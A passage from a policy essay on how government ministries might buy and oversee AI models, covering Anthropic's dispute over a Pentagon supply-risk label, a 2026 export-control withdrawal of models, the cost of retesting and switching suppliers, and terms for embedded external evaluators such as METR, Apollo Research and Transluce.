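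On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018. In November the case was still open and the second designation remained in force.

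The Pentagon is right that a government needs to know before an operation begins whether its supplier objects. But Anthropic wrote its two limits into the contract, where the department could plan around them, and according to the California court the company had no technical means of enforcing them. The appeals court's worry about the next version of the model is more serious. It applies just as much to companies that accept "all lawful uses", because accepting that clause doesn't show how the next round of training will change the model's answers. At the hearing in May, one of the majority judges called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Changing suppliers wouldn't solve this problem, because another company's model would also be a black box.

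One of Anthropic's limits would have kept a person involved in decisions to kill, which was more human control than its customer would accept in a contract. People who welcome that limit should still want it in a statute, because voters didn't choose the company and it can drop a contract term in the next negotiation.

### Nineteen days in June

A supplier can also become unable to keep its promises. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A June executive order had called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the article describes the result as licensing in practice.

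A European or Asian ministry that had built its night desk around one of those models would have lost it for 19 days because of a foreign government's decision. Its contract would have been little help, since the supplier had no choice. A ministry that plans only for a supplier's bankruptcy or bad faith is unprepared for this kind of interruption, which has already happened.

### What independence costs

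A ministry can ask for a fixed version of a model, installed on a government cloud that the supplier cannot reach. The California court's findings about Claude suggest that this is technically possible. It prevents the supplier from changing the model without the ministry's knowledge. However, the fixed model also keeps its known faults and falls behind newer models, and the supplier will eventually want to stop supporting it. The ministry gains the right to decide when to change models, but it will still have to do so at some point.

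The ministry then needs to retest after each change, which can take weeks. Suppose the old version leaves an important fact out of 2 per cent of its summaries, and the ministry wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing if the new version does so in 4 per cent. By the usual statistical test, it needs about 1,140 summaries from each version. If a specialist takes ten minutes to check a summary, checking the new version alone takes 190 hours, or about five weeks of one person's time. The ministry can cut this work considerably by running both versions on the same reports and checking the summaries against a list of the facts that each must contain. But someone has to write that list and keep it from the supplier, so that the supplier doesn't train its next model on it.

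Wei and Shu would go further and make models replaceable. In their design, models from several companies send answers in one standard format to state-owned software, which assigns each task to a model, applies the state's rules and keeps the logs. They suggest that buyers ask whether the work could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification. Japan's Defence Ministry also wants to avoid relying on one vendor.

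This advice is good but expensive to follow, and Wei and Shu do not estimate the cost. The ministry would have to pay for a second contract and a second round of tests, and probably for repeating much of the security approval, which took the State Department about a year for StateChat. Because models differ in what they tend to recommend, switching to the spare during a crisis could also change the advice officials receive. Officials should therefore use the spare for some routine work every week so that they know how it behaves.

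Contracts can give the ministry notice of updates, the right to run its own tests, and access to the supplier's test results and a description of its training data. Suppliers guard this information from competitors and will charge for it or refuse to share it. A small foreign ministry has little leverage alone, so governments would do better to negotiate together. They should also name their auditors in the contract. Otherwise the supplier may show its test results to the ministry on condition that nobody else sees them, which would exclude the inspector general.

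A ministry has the most independence when it runs a model with published weights on its own computers, because nobody outside can update the model or take it away. The ministry then needs its own machines and engineers, though technology companies can usually outbid it for the engineers, and it may have to accept a weaker model. It also inherits whatever the original developer trained into the model. This may still be worth the money for encrypted cables and crisis work, but it plainly isn't for correcting the grammar of a speech.

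### Evaluators inside the AI companies

AI companies began letting outsiders work inside their offices in October 2026. Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, equipment, desks and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls into them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions even when it cannot publish all the evidence behind them. Security ministries face a similar problem.

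METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Redactions had hardly affected the conclusions of METR's earlier review of four companies, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR's deeper access in the later assessment seems to have left outsiders with less of the evidence, probably because the evaluators saw more information that was worth withholding.

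OpenAI's terms, announced in November, are tighter. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes six weeks of unpaid work by staff whom OpenAI must approve. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

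Apollo Research, another evaluator, has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to publicly explain the limits of its work as essential. Apollo needs that right because, under a rule quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), it cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

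*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) had answered that question with a flat no before METR's team started working inside the company. It argued that METR had too few staff, that its staff had social ties to Anthropic's, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. The point about revocation is the strongest, because Anthropic compares METR to the examiners who work inside banks, and a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

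### What a ministry's evaluator would need

A ministry could also give evaluators a desk and an access card, but most of the terms would have to change. Parliament or an independent commissioner should appoint and pay the evaluators for a fixed period that the minister cannot cut short. The ministry would still vet them for security, but somebody outside it should hear appeals, since the ministry could easily use vetting to keep out a critic.

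The ministry will have to remove secrets from the report before publication, and it will be tempted to remove embarrassing material too. A judge such as the Investigatory Powers Commissioner could rule on disputed redactions. The full report should go to the parliamentary intelligence committee, much as Transluce's goes to OpenAI's safety committee. The public version should state whether the removed material affected the conclusions.

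OpenAI's rule about conversations would do real damage in a ministry. An evaluator would learn the most from a desk officer who admits that AI summaries reach the minister too late for anyone to check them. If the ministry had to attest to that before anyone could publish it, few officers would bother to say it. Evaluators should be able to interview staff in confidence and report what several of them said without naming anyone.

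METR and Apollo mainly want to know whether a model is dangerous, while a ministry's evaluators would want to know whether people still make the decisions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself, and a ministry's evaluators would mostly study those procedures. They could run planted-error tests designed outside the office and be in the room when an urgent submission came up late at night. Six weeks is too short for this, because the ministry may not have a crisis in that time. After several years, the evaluators may grow too friendly with the people they watch, so they should rotate.

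Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings do not affect decisions. To make findings harder for the minister to ignore, a ministry could promise to answer each one in writing within, say, 30 days, with a copy to the committee. Embedded evaluation would take scarce specialists with high clearances away from other work, and some officials would write more guardedly with an outsider working nearby.

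When a government buys an AI model, it could connect evaluators inside the ministry, who would still know little about the model, with those inside the AI company, who know nothing about the ministry. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic hopes to have a plan ready by 15 December for how governments could help such evaluators, for example by paying for them or protecting their independence. A large customer could also ask that its own cleared auditors be allowed to read the evaluators' reports before the company redacts them.
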